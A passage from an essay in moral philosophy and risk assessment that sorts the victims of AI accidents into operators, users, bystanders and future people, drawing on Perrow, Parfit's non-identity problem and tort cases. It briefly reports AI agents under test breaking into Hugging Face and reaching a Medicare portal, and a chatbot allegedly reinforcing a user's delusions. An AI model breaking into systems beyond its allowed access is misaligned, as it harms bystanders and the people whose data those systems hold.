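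Data labellers, who mark up text or images so that a model can learn from them, belong with other staff because they are paid to work on the system but have no control over the finished product. They do this work before anyone runs the system, perhaps in another country. The harm they suffer is often not an accident in Perrow's sense. If a labeller sorts violent images all day so that a filter can learn to block them, the images may harm her even though everything is going to plan, as with a factory that emits smoke as designed. But if a fault sends her far worse material than anyone intended, she is the victim of an accident.

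Fernández Llorca and colleagues list annotators, another name for labellers, among the many parties behind an AI product, and say that having so many parties makes it hard for victims to work out who was responsible. A labeller's mistake might contribute to a crash years later, but she would not be an operator, because she was not running the system when it failed.

### Chatbot users and their relatives

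Somebody chatting with an AI is a user with a little control. He can rephrase a question or close the window, but he can't change how the model works. If he gives an AI agent access to his files and sets it to work, he takes on more of the operator's role, because he is then one of the few people who can stop it.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In a 2025 lawsuit, her estate alleges that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had reinforced his paranoid delusions. If this unproven allegation is true, the system harmed Soelberg, a user, and through him harmed Adams, a bystander who was not in the conversation.

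Although the killing was deliberate, the case counts as an accident here because the alleged failure came earlier, in the chatbot's replies to a man who was losing touch with reality. Those replies could do harm without OpenAI intending them. An assessor who starts from a list of account holders would probably consider the danger to someone like Soelberg but overlook someone like Adams.

### Organisations and the people whose data they hold

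In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR both reported the break-in the following month. In other incidents that year, agents reached an Australian Medicare portal and a person who maintains open-source software.

Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test. It is an AI company, and its staff presumably know far more than most people about the risks of AI agents, but they were not running or using these agents.

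It's less clear that a company should count as a victim in its own right. Perrow's classes are classes of people. If an assessor adds a company's losses to those of its owners, employees and customers, she may count the same harm twice. I would rather she identified the people affected through the company. For Hugging Face, they include the staff who dealt with the break-in and the developers who keep their work there. For a Medicare portal, they include the patients whose details the health system holds.

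These people use Hugging Face or Medicare, but they were not using the agents. A patient who lets a health service keep her records has not agreed to let somebody else's AI agent read them, so she is a bystander too. Whether she is a victim depends on how far the agent gets. If it reaches a portal but does not read her records, she has been put at risk but has not suffered the harm of having them read.

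Maintainers are a simpler case because they are individuals. They often work unpaid, and they do not become an AI company's staff because it relies on their code. They may deal with agents directly, for example by reviewing code an agent has submitted, but they are doing their own work when somebody else's agent turns up in it. They are bystanders in roughly the same way as the job applicant.

There is some evidence that organisations get better treatment than individuals after an accident. Richards and colleagues compare two responses by Microsoft, which published a blog post after its chatbot Tay harmed users, but launched a formal investigation within a month of a different incident that harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call their evidence tentative, and two incidents can't establish much. If the pattern is real, it is a further reason to consider the individuals an organisation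 serves, not just the organisation.

### Who appears in the incident reports

Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the public AI Incident Database. They found that 39% of the incidents harmed or nearly harmed the public, 35% users and 34% vulnerable individuals.

These figures add up to 108% even before counting employees, organisations and the remaining groups, because the categories overlap. One incident can harm several groups, and one person can belong to two. A schoolchild, for example, counts as vulnerable because of her age and as a member of the public because she can't opt out of school.

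The 39% figure is also not the share of incidents with third-party victims. Richards and colleagues use "public" to mean people harmed during ordinary civic activities that they cannot avoid, such as walking down the street or visiting a hospital, and some hospital patients are users in Perrow's sense. They put job applicants and shop customers in a separate group, "participants", for people who have to deal with AI because they are doing something else. A 16-month-old boy hit by a security robot in a shopping centre was a bystander on the five tests, but he could perhaps have gone into either of these groups.

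The other groups don't match Perrow's classes either. "Employee" covers both operators and other staff, so an injured safety driver and an injured cleaner fall into the same group. "Vulnerable" and "prominent" describe the person, not their relation to the system. Another group, for nature, covers cases such as rhinos that poachers harmed after an AI monitoring system missed them.

The incidents are also not a representative sample, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge. The database depends on news and trade media, almost all of it in English, and journalists tend to report what is surprising or controversial. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. The percentages are a reasonable guide to who appears in the database, but we can't infer from a four-point gap between the public and users which group AI harms more often in the world.

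### Deployers and affected persons

The database also records a developer, which produces the system, and a deployer, which is responsible for it in use. In almost 45% of the incidents, the same party filled both roles. These terms are about responsibility, so the deployer is often a company, whereas a first-party victim is always a person. In Tempe, for example, Uber was the deployer and its employee was the operator.

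The EU's 2024 AI Act makes a similar distinction. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. It also refers to "affected persons" but does not define the term. Its term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so an operator under the Act need not be the person using the system.

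| Person | Relation to the system | Group in Richards and colleagues | Role under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctor using a diagnostic tool | Operator | Employee | Works for the deployer |
| Patient whom the tool helps to treat | User | Public | Affected person |
| Job applicant facing screening software | Bystander | Participant | Affected person |
| Passer-by whom police software misidentifies | Bystander | Public | Affected person |
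| Person chatting with an AI at home | User | User | Not a deployer |

The term "affected person" covers the patient, the applicant and the passer-by. That makes sense in a law meant to protect all of them, but the term is too broad for an assessor who wants to know whether the victim chose to use the system.

A civil liability rule can also protect victims in more than one class. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to hold a party liable for an AI accident if that party created a disproportionate risk compared with the victim's own activity. A toddler in a shopping centre poses almost no risk to a security robot, so the proposal would help him. It could also help a passenger in a self-driving taxi, who is a user.

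### Which tests do the sorting

Operators control the system, meaning that they can intervene and it is their job to do so. The ability alone is not enough, because anyone standing near an emergency stop button has it. Other staff differ from users and bystanders in that they are paid.

Users, unlike bystanders, receive a service that the system is meant to give them. Other benefits don't make someone a user. People downwind of a fertiliser plant, for example, are still bystanders even though they may eat cheaper food because of it.

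A victim's knowledge of the risk does not show which class they belong to. Hugging Face's staff were well-informed bystanders, and McGee may have been a badly informed user. Consent is a slightly better guide, since users have usually agreed to something, but an unconscious patient has agreed to nothing and is still a user of the robot that operates on him. If bystanders deserve extra weight because they did not know about a risk or accept it, an assessor would have to check both points in each case rather than infer them from the victim's class.

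Some people belong to two classes at once. A private driver supervising Autopilot is both an operator and a user, and so is someone who runs an AI agent on her own files. If such a person dies, the assessor should count one death and record both classes. The overlap matters only if the two classes have different weights. It would often be sensible to classify the person by what they were doing when the system failed, so a safety driver who rides home in one of the company's robotaxis counts as a user for that journey. This doesn't help with the private driver, who uses the car by operating it. For him, the assessor could calculate the total under each weight and see whether the choice changes the decision.

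## Whether future people can be victims of an accident

An assessor can ask what operators, users and bystanders were each doing when a system failed, but most members of Perrow's fourth class did not exist yet. The class also combines people in very different positions, some of whom may not be victims.

### Four groups in the fourth class

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow included fetuses in the fourth class of victims, but Williams and Yampolskiy limit it to future generations. Under their definition, a baby injured in the womb by a gas leak would have to count as a bystander. That makes some sense, since the fetus already exists at the time of the accident.

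The people in Perrow's class fall into four groups, depending on whether they would exist with the accident and without it.

| Group | Example | Exists with the accident | Exists without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetuses | A baby whose mother breathes in toxic gas while pregnant | Yes, if it survives | Yes |
| People who will exist anyway | A child conceived a week after a leak that nobody has noticed | Yes | Yes |
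| People who exist because of the accident | A child whose parents met in an evacuation centre | Yes | No |
| People who never exist because of the accident | The children a dead passenger would have had | No | Yes |

Fewer future people would exist regardless of an accident than one might expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, changing the timing of a conception by even a split second would very probably mean that a different sperm reached the egg, producing a different person. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. An accident that empties a city changes when thousands of people conceive children, and with whom. After a century, there may be hardly anyone in the region who would have existed without the accident.

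A hidden accident is different because it doesn't affect people's lives until somebody discovers it. Suppose an AI agent corrupts the only copy of some old property deeds, and nobody opens the file for forty years. A woman born twenty years after the accident would almost certainly have been born even if it hadn't happened. If she loses her house because she can't prove she owns it, an accident that happened before her conception has made her worse off.

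### How an accident could reach later people

Lasting contamination has already happened without AI. Forty years after the Chernobyl disaster, the land nearest the reactor is still closed to ordinary settlement. Harm can also reach later people through their mothers' bodies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Granddaughter of DES Victim Cannot Sue* (1991), doctors gave the synthetic hormone DES to millions of pregnant women over about thirty years to prevent miscarriages, until researchers linked it to rare cancers in daughters who had been exposed as fetuses. Whether DES also harms the daughters' own children was in dispute.

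No publicly known AI accident has caused contamination or disease that lasted for generations. An AI that controlled a chemical plant, a reactor or a biological laboratory could cause such harm, and the accident would be physically much like those Perrow studied.

Fires and floods have destroyed archives that later generations needed. An AI agent with the right access could do the same to digital records, or damage infrastructure that takes decades to rebuild. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes such access plausible, but harm that would reach later generations is still conjecture. Researchers have built a test for a small version of the problem. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated worlds in which one task is to get from one place to another without irreversibly changing the surroundings.

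An accident could also harm future people through institutions. Suppose a government hands its welfare decisions to a faulty AI and dismisses the staff who knew the old rules. Fifty years later, nobody may be able to run the system without the AI or even describe what it replaced. This is conjecture too, and it would be hard to confirm even if it happened, because the fact that nobody has changed an institution back doesn't show that nobody ever could.

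Extinction is the most speculative route. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that no existing AI system posed such a threat, but they took the possibility seriously for future systems more intelligent than people. They suggest, for example, that such a system might destroy the Earth while exploring, just because nobody had tried it. Some AI systems explore by occasionally taking random actions, which is harmless in a video game but dangerous in a system with real power.

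### The non-identity problem

Suppose an AI opens the wrong valve at a pesticide plant and contaminates a region's groundwater for two centuries. The authorities evacuate a million people and let them return a few years later. A hundred years on, the residents live to about 70 instead of 80, but they are glad to be alive. It seems obvious that the accident harmed them. Parfit's non-identity problem is an argument that it did not:

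1. An outcome is worse, and the conduct that led to it is wrong, only if it is worse for somebody who exists or will exist.
2. A person could not have come from a different egg and sperm.
3. The evacuation changed when the region's people had children, and with whom, so almost none of the residents a century later would have existed without the accident.
4. These residents have lives worth living.
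5. Someone with a life worth living is not worse off than if they had never existed.

The last four premises imply that the accident was not worse for the residents. Given that, the first premise, the person-affecting view, implies that their shorter lives do not make the outcome worse or the company's carelessness wrong.

The company isn't fully excused, because it also harmed people who were alive at the time and some who would have been born anyway. The philosopher David Heyd gives the example of someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Even if burying the glass affected which child that person had, the glass could still injure a neighbour's child. But the groundwater stays poisoned for two centuries, and within a few generations none of the people it harms would have been born anyway.

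In Parfit's best-known example, a community deliberately uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. His "risky policy" case, in which buried nuclear waste kills people centuries later, is closer to an accident.

Whether future people were harmed can depend on which event the assessor considers. Suppose a company builds an AI-run plant in 2030, and one night in 2130 the AI fails and fatally poisons people in their sleep. These people would probably never have existed if the company hadn't built the plant, but they would have survived if the AI had worked properly that night. The failure therefore harmed them, whether or not the decision to build the plant did. An engineer who could have prevented the failure in 2130 can't appeal to the non-identity problem, though the people who approved the plant a century earlier perhaps could.

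### Replies to the problem

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. David Boonin argues that it seems wrong only because we confuse these unusual cases with ordinary ones, in which people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by someone. It is hard to believe that this confusion explains the views of philosophers who have worked on the problem for decades, know the difference, and still think that the community should not have used up its resources.

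Another reply is that a person can suffer harm without being worse off overall. In Seana Shiffrin's example, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits you on the head. You may be richer on balance, but the bar has still hurt you. Eduardo Rivera-López argues that creating a child whose quality of life falls below some normal level harms the child, even if the child's life is worth living. The residents with poisoned groundwater could then be victims.

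The main difficulty is explaining why this kind of harm should count against anyone. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest puts him in a bad state, but we don't hold it against her if that was the only way to save his life. Likewise, the residents could not have had the lives they are glad to have without their illnesses. The threshold for a normal lifespan is also hard to set. If it is 65 years, residents who die at 70 have suffered no harm, but if it is 75, almost everyone born before modern medicine was harmed by being born.

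A reply based on rights does not depend on showing harm. James Woodward describes an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved the man's life, but it still violated his right not to face discrimination. On this view, the company may have violated the residents' right to safe water, or to be born into good enough circumstances, without making them worse off.

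Parfit responded that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right. A more damaging objection is that the argument also condemns innocent people. If a child has a right not to be born into a region with poisoned water, a couple who live there and can't leave would violate that right by having a baby. That seems much too harsh. A possible solution is to say that the company, unlike the parents, wronged the residents by exploiting them, since it saved money at their expense. But this works only if someone gained, and some accidents result from carelessness that saved nobody any money. It would be odd if the residents then had no complaint.

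Roberts (2024), who wrote the encyclopedia entry, defends a reply based on probability. Before the accident, nobody knows which of countless possible people will be born. One of them, Harry, might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of being born whether or not the company is careful. If he is born, he will live for 80 years if it is careful and 70 if it is not. The carelessness therefore lowers his expected years of life, and if he is born into the contaminated region, he can say it made things worse for him.

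This depends on Harry being about as likely to be born with the accident as without it. Suppose his parents come from towns whose people would rarely have met without the evacuation, so the accident makes his birth ten times more likely. His expected years of life are then higher with the accident too. An assessor who knew the evacuation plan could predict some of this.

The most common reply is to reject the first premise and adopt an impersonal view, on which an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. On this view, it is worse for a million people to live to 70 than for a different million to live to 80, because there are ten million fewer years of life, even though no individual lost any. On the simplest impersonal view, the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives.

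The problem with the total view is that it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each have a total of 80 billion. If that billion and 99 billion more all had lives barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each, the total would be 100 billion. The total view ranks the second outcome higher, even though the first billion people are much worse off in it. By the same reasoning, an accident that left everyone with a life barely worth living could count as an improvement if it raised the birth rate enough.

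The average view avoids this, but it implies that having a very happy child makes the world worse if everybody else is even happier. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) proposed as a compromise that an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. He meant this as only one principle among several. The principle is hard to test because he did not specify how much each way should count.

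An assessor can evaluate many accidents with a one-for-one comparison. If about the same number of people will live in the region with or without the accident, she can compare the people who will live there with those who would have lived there instead. Conventional risk assessment already does something like this. An assessor who predicts 500 early deaths among "the region's residents in 2130" doesn't know who they will be, and she doesn't subtract the people who owe their existence to the accident. Parfit objected that no familiar moral principle explains why it should matter that "the residents", as a description, are worse off when no actual resident is. This is a problem for someone who wants to keep the person-affecting view, but not for an assessor who accepts that it doesn't matter which particular people exist. She can accept this without accepting the total view. But the one-for-one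 comparison doesn't work when an accident changes how many people there will be.

### Injury before conception in New York

New York's highest court has dealt with several of these groups. In *Woods v. Lancet*, it allowed a child to sue over an injury suffered in the womb, a ruling that protects fetuses. In *Park v. Chessin*, a couple had lost a baby to an inherited kidney disease, and their obstetrician told them there was practically no chance it would happen again. They had a second child, who died of the same disease before the age of three. The court rejected the claim made on that child's behalf because it held that the law could not compare an impaired life with the alternative, no life at all. This is close to the non-identity problem. Most courts elsewhere have also rejected such "wrongful life" claims.

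The court then considered people who, it assumed, would have existed anyway. In December 1971, an abortion at Bellevue Hospital perforated Ruth Albala's uterus. She conceived her son Jeffrey almost four years later, and his family alleged that her injury had damaged his brain. She settled her own claim for $175,000, but the court rejected Jeffrey's. Writing for the majority in *Albala v. City of New York*, Wachtler (1981) accepted that Jeffrey would probably have been born healthy without the alleged negligence, and did not dispute that a doctor could have foreseen harm to a later child. But he saw no reasonable way to limit liability. If the hospital was liable, he argued, a careless motorist might have to compensate a child conceived years after a crash that injured the mother. He also argued that doctors might refuse to give a woman a life-saving treatment for fear of lawsuits from children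 she had not yet conceived.

*Enright v. Eli Lilly* extended the refusal to a mass-market drug. Karen Enright's grandmother took DES in 1959 while pregnant with Karen's mother, Patricia, whose reproductive system it allegedly damaged. Karen was born prematurely and had severe cerebral palsy. An intermediate court, in an opinion by Casey (1990), let her claim against the manufacturers go ahead, but the highest court dismissed it in 1991 by five votes to one. Patricia could sue for her own injuries, but Karen could not because Patricia was injured before conceiving her. Wachtler, by then the chief judge, wrote that the effects of DES "may extend for generations" and that the court had a duty to keep liability "within manageable limits", according to the Los Angeles Times. He also worried that drug companies would hold back useful medicines.

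Judge Hancock, dissenting in *Enright v. Eli Lilly & Co*, found it ironic that the majority excused the companies from paying because DES's effects could stay hidden and reach another generation, when in his view this was what made the drug especially bad. He also thought deterrence was irrelevant, since the companies had stopped selling DES to pregnant women long before, and that Karen was harmed no less than the victims who could sue.

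Hancock's argument about fairness was the stronger one. Wachtler's worry about limits is reasonable for a court, but it does not show that Karen was not a victim. The majority never denied that DES could injure the descendants of women exposed to it. It limited who could sue, and other American courts had set different limits. *Albala* mentions three cases in which they accepted claims for injuries before conception. New York has kept its rule. The New York Courts published a decision applying it in 2007, and New York Appellate Digest (2022) reports another, about a baby born with spina bifida whose mother had taken a drug for epilepsy.

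All the judges in *Albala* also took for granted that Jeffrey would have existed without the injury. Parfit would have doubted it. Ruth Albala conceived him almost four years after the injury. The injury and her lawsuit must have affected her life in that time, and without them she would very probably have had a different child. If the judges had taken this seriously, his case would have been hard to distinguish from *Park*. So would many claims about injuries long before conception, including those that other states allow. In practice, the law treats such a child as someone who would have existed anyway, which is also the natural assumption for a risk assessment.

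An assessor should include people like Karen even though a court would not compensate them. If anything, the assessor should look at them more carefully, because a company that will never have to pay them has less reason to protect them.

### Extinction

An accident that killed everybody would leave nobody to live with poisoned water. Apart from the fetuses who died with their mothers, the fourth class would contain only people who never came to exist. Williams and Yampolskiy's definition gives a strange result in this case, because without future generations there would be no fourth parties, and the most distant victims of the worst possible accident would be bystanders.

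On a person-affecting view, people who are never born because of an accident are not among its victims. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Extinction would still be a catastrophe on this view, because it would kill some eight billion people who want to go on living. If the accident instead made everyone infertile but left them otherwise healthy, the harm would be what living people lost, such as the children they had hoped for and the care they would need in old age.

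On the total view, every happy life that an accident prevents is a loss. If an accident caused extinction and enough people would otherwise have lived, their absence could be a greater loss than all the deaths. How much greater depends on how many people would have lived. But on the average view, which is also impersonal, extinction is a loss to the future only if later people would have raised the average.

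The total view also has awkward implications for ordinary accidents. A 20-year-old who dies in a car crash might have had children and grandchildren, so her death would count for far more than a 70-year-old's, even ignoring the years of life each lost. Other people may partly offset the lost births by having more children after a crash, which would be impossible after extinction.

Leaving the never-born out altogether conflicts with most people's belief that it is wrong to create a child whose life would be so miserable that it was worse than no life. Most people also believe that a happy life does not count in favour of creating someone, and Jeff McMahan calls this pair of beliefs the asymmetry. Suppose that 990 of the next 1,000 people would be happy and ten would be miserable. If only the ten count, then considering these thousand alone, it would be better for none of them to be born.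 Applied to everyone who might ever live, the same reasoning makes extinction a benefit that we would have to weigh against the harm to people alive now.

Roberts argues that the asymmetry is at least consistent. On this view, a loss matters morally only if the person exists in the world where it occurs, so a miserable child's suffering counts but a happy child's loss from never being born doesn't. This answers the charge of contradiction, but the implication about extinction remains, since an empty world contains no losses that matter.

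Giving the happy lives of possible people some weight, though less than the lives of people who will exist anyway, would avoid that implication. McMahan discusses a couple deciding whether to have a third child, who would be very happy but a burden on the two children they already have. The couple has to balance the child's happy life against that burden. Balancing is plausible for extinction too, but nobody has worked out how much a life that never begins should count against a life cut short. An assessor who adds the two into one total chooses that weight for her readers, so she should report people who are never born separately from people who die.

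## Whether bystanders should count for more than operators and users

The puzzles about future people don't apply to an operator, a passenger and a pedestrian who die in an accident, because all three were already alive. Each loses the rest of their life. On the simplest view, the three deaths count equally, whatever each person's connection to the system that failed.

Suppose a company with a large fleet of robotaxis is considering making them brake less sharply. Fewer vehicles would run into them from behind, but they would take longer to stop for people on the road. The company expects the change to save four passengers a year and kill three more pedestrians. If all deaths count equally, it should go ahead, because one more person a year will survive. If a pedestrian's death counts w times as much as a passenger's, the change does more harm than good when 3w is greater than 4, so any weight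 above about 1.33 reverses the decision.

Besides being simple, equal weighting reflects the fact that most people are passengers at some times and pedestrians at others. If everyone in the city rode and walked about equally, the new braking would lower everyone's chance of dying. Giving pedestrians extra weight would then make the same people less safe overall in order to protect them while they are on foot. It is also hard to justify valuing a commuter's life a third more once she steps out of the taxi. But in a real city, some people can't afford robotaxis, and they would face the extra danger without getting the benefit.

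Giving bystanders extra weight could also worsen an existing bias. Zeckhauser and Viscusi, in *Risk Within Reason* (1990), argue that society overreacts to some unlikely but dramatic risks and puts too little effort into voluntary ones, such as those from cars and diet. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses their complaint and notes that most premature deaths do not happen in collective disasters. The complaint isn't decisive, because an official who does little about smoking may fully value smokers' lives but respect their choice to smoke.

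### Consent to the risk

People may take risks with their own lives that others may not impose on them. A mountaineer may accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on a climb, but she may not impose that chance on a stranger to make her climb easier. Bystanders, unlike most operators and users, have not accepted the risk, so on this argument a company should take more care to protect them.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much choice affects the risks people accept. He compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits, assuming that past accident records show which risks society finds acceptable. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones (quoted in Otway and Cohen, *Revealed Preferences*, 1975).

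Otway and Cohen tested this figure on Starr's data. Starr had drawn separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. On both, the accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so the gap between them stayed the same. When Otway and Cohen fitted the curves by computer, the accepted risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and roughly 6 for involuntary ones. With those exponents, each doubling of the benefit shrinks the gap by a factor of about 20, until the curves cross and people accept as much involuntary risk as voluntary risk.

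The new curves aren't reliable either. Starr had only four involuntary activities, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, at an arbitrary level of benefit. Otway and Cohen left that one out, so their involuntary curve depends on three points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. They admitted that so few points don't really justify fitting a curve. Calling motor vehicles an involuntary risk is also odd, since most drivers decide to drive.

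Otway and Cohen still believed that choice and control play an important part in which risks people accept. But even if the figure of 1,000 were correct, it would be absurd as a moral weight, because a company would have to prefer a design that killed 900 passengers to one that killed a single pedestrian. Starr compared the levels of risk people tolerate in separate activities, not how they would trade one death against another.

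Consent also doesn't reduce the loss. A passenger who accepts a small chance of dying in a crash hasn't agreed that her death would matter less. At most, she has given up some of her right to complain about the risk.

Operators and users may not have given up much of their claim to protection by accepting a risk. A warehouse worker in a town with one large employer can refuse to work beside a robot only by going without a wage. Many AI users don't know what risks they are accepting, as may have been true of the Tesla driver George McGee. A robotaxi passenger knows that cars sometimes crash, but she probably doesn't know that last night's software update made a crash more likely. Some users are children, who haven't agreed to the risks themselves. A father who buys his nine-year-old a robot toy can accept some risks on her behalf, but he usually knows far less about the toy than the manufacturer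 does.

If protection should depend on consent, a company should ask who has given it. The child with the toy would get as much protection as a passer-by, and an informed adult who chose a risky hobby would get less. This is easier to defend than giving extra weight to all bystanders, but it no longer follows Perrow's classes.

### Pay and benefit

It can seem fair for those who gain from a risky activity to bear its risks. On that view, a pedestrian who gains nothing from the robotaxi that hits her has a stronger claim to protection than its passenger or a paid operator.

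Wages are poor evidence that workers have been compensated for danger. Starr found that miners' accident rates rose with about the cube of their pay, as if they accepted more danger in return for more money. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a wage pays for the work itself, and that danger accounted for at most about 10% of industrial wages. They also found that small coal mines in the United States generally paid less than large ones, although they had more accidents. There may have been other reasons for the difference in pay, but an assessor can't assume that a worker's wage already includes enough compensation for danger.

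The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, unless the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. He allowed this exception because an absolute right would forbid almost everything, since anyone who drives to the shops might hit somebody. Under the exception, you may drive past my house because I may drive past yours, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive.

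The exception is difficult to apply because the result depends on what the new braking is compared with. Suppose human drivers would kill 20 pedestrians a year in the city, and robotaxis doing the same journeys kill 8, or would kill 11 with the new braking. A pedestrian who never takes a taxi would still be safer than with human drivers, but less safe than if the company had left the brakes alone. The company will want to compare the whole service with human driving. The pedestrian can reply that nobody is proposing to bring the human drivers back, so the company is only deciding whether to change the brakes, and that change only harms her.

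Her reply seems right where the company can easily keep the old brakes. Otherwise, a company that had once saved many pedestrians could gradually take away the safety they had gained, using each software update to benefit its customers. If each update also made the taxis cheaper and she sometimes used them, the updates together might still benefit her, so an assessor would have to look at more than one.

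Hansson's right also belongs to workers and users. Someone with a dangerous job and terrible pay could have a stronger complaint than a bystander who faces a tiny risk from a technology that has made her life much easier. The difference is that bystanders are more likely to get none of the benefits.

### Who decides

In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), Hélène Hermansson and Hansson distinguished the people exposed to a risk, the people who decide on it and the people who benefit from it. One person can have all three roles, as the mountaineer does. Problems arise when different people have these roles, especially when the decision-maker profits from somebody else's exposure.

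Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply these roles to AI. They define an ethical risk as any risk associated with an AI system that may cause one party to fail in an ethical responsibility towards another. They use the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's classification to show how one party can depend on another's decisions.

| Relationship | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
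| Paternalist | Robotaxi developer | Passenger | Passenger |
| Guarantor | Microsoft, which promises to pay its AI users' legal costs in copyright disputes | The users | Microsoft |
| Negative externality | Developer of an AI that designs surgical tools | The developer | Technician who makes the tools on a 3D printer |
| Adjudicatory | Regulator | Robotaxi company | Pedestrian |

A person's class does not determine how much power they have over the risk. The technician in the third row is paid to work with the system's designs, so she belongs with other staff, not with bystanders. Yet Douglas and colleagues put her in the relationship that seems most like a pedestrian's, in which someone else makes the decision and profits from it.

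Douglas and colleagues are most concerned about domination, or arbitrary power over others. Following the philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm, they count a risk as dominating if the exposed person depends on the decision-maker, has less power, and can't limit the decision-maker's ability to impose the risk. They conclude that a robotaxi developer dominates other road users but not its passengers, because they chose the ride and the developer is accountable to them.

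The contrast between passengers and other road users is a little too sharp. Douglas and colleagues themselves describe the passenger's relationship with the developer as paternalist, because the developer controls the risks and she has to take the car as it is. Other road users can campaign for a ban, and the developer has to obey traffic laws. Douglas and colleagues accept that laws can limit domination. If a city held public hearings before licensing robotaxis and could withdraw the licence, its pedestrians might have more influence over the cars than a passenger gets by tapping a button on her phone.

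### The chance to inspect or avoid the danger

In March 1962, Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a new Rambler station wagon in California. Less than two months later, after 2,751 miles, a piece of metal dropped from the underside while she was driving and dug into the road. The Rambler swerved across the road and hit a vehicle belonging to Anna May Waters. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had been disconnected before the crash. The trial judge dismissed both women's claims after hearing their evidence, but the California Supreme Court revived them in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969).

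Waters was driving her own car, so she was a bystander to the Rambler. The manufacturer and dealer argued that strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness, should protect only buyers and users. The judges disagreed and said that, if anything, "bystanders should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user", because a buyer can inspect a car for defects and choose a reputable maker and dealer, while a bystander usually can't. A later court quoted this reasoning in *Caruth v. Mariani*.

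The remark about greater protection went further than the decision, which gave Waters the same protection as Elmore. The point about inspection was also weak, because the law already assumed that buyers would not inspect. The California rule covered a product that a manufacturer sells "knowing that it is to be used without inspection for defects". Elmore had noticed that the car shook at 60 to 65 mph and asked her husband to try it. He could barely feel it, and neither of them thought it worth her missing work to take the car in. They probably could not have found a badly connected drive shaft themselves.

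A robotaxi passenger is even less able to judge the risk, since she can't see the software and the company can change it overnight. Being able to choose a company helps her more, because she can avoid a firm whose cars have a bad record, while a pedestrian has no say over which cars come down her street.

But the expected deaths should already reflect this advantage, since fewer passengers will die if they can wear seat belts or avoid riding with the worst company. The four passengers the new braking would save would have died despite such precautions. Their earlier chance to avoid the danger is a poor reason to give their lives less weight.

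Who should take precautions depends partly on who can easily avoid the harm. Where users can easily protect themselves, a car company can reasonably ask them to. It can't reasonably ask pedestrians to learn the quirks of each new version of its software, so it has to protect them by changing the cars.

### Risks that run in one direction

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that victims are entitled to compensation when someone exposes them to a risk greater in degree and different in kind from any they impose in return. A pilot endangers the people under the flight path, who do nothing to endanger the plane. If the plane crashes into a house, the homeowner has a claim even if the pilot was careful. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither has a claim after a collision unless the other created more than the normal risk by flying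 carelessly.

Fletcher's underlying principle is that everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everybody else. He contrasted it with a reasonableness approach, under which a victim gets no compensation if the benefits of the risky activity exceeded its costs. In a note about the article for *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he described his own principle as Kantian and the rival one as utilitarian.

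Whether a risk counts as equal depends on the surroundings. Fletcher discusses an English case in which water from a new reservoir broke into an old mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mine owner won. Fletcher thought the mine owner should have lost if the reservoir had been in textile country, among many other dams and reservoirs, because the neighbours would all have been exposing each other to floods.

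Lior (2020), in *The AI Accident Network*, uses Fletcher's principle to defend strict liability for harm that AI causes. The better-known approach to strict liability, from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, puts the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Lior argues that Fletcher's principle should be reconsidered because people in a networked society can harm each other in new ways. To find the liable party, she maps the victims, the AI and the companies involved as points in a network. According to Williams and Yampolskiy's summary, she considers factors including how many connections each point has and how central it is.

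Fletcher's principle gives a clear answer in some AI cases. The developers who kept their work at Hugging Face had done nothing to OpenAI comparable to what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But two companies that both release poorly tested agents onto the internet could be like the two pilots, with no strict liability between them, though each would still owe compensation to people who run no agents. The network map is less persuasive, because a company that rents out computers may be connected to thousands of AI systems without having chosen how risky any of them would be.

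Reciprocity does not single out bystanders, either. A plane passenger endangers the pilot no more than a homeowner on the ground does, so she has as good a claim as the homeowner. And a lorry driver may be a bystander to a robotaxi's software while posing far more danger to the robotaxi than it does to him. Fletcher would give the passenger a claim but perhaps not the lorry driver, whereas extra weight for bystanders would favour the lorry driver over the passenger.

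Fletcher also didn't think unequal risks should usually stop an activity. He accepted that society may often need to distribute risk unevenly, and he treated compensation as a substitute for the equal security the victim lost. On that view, planes should keep flying, but airlines should pay for the houses their planes hit. Compensation works less well for deaths, since the victim never receives the money.

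### Whether markets protect customers better

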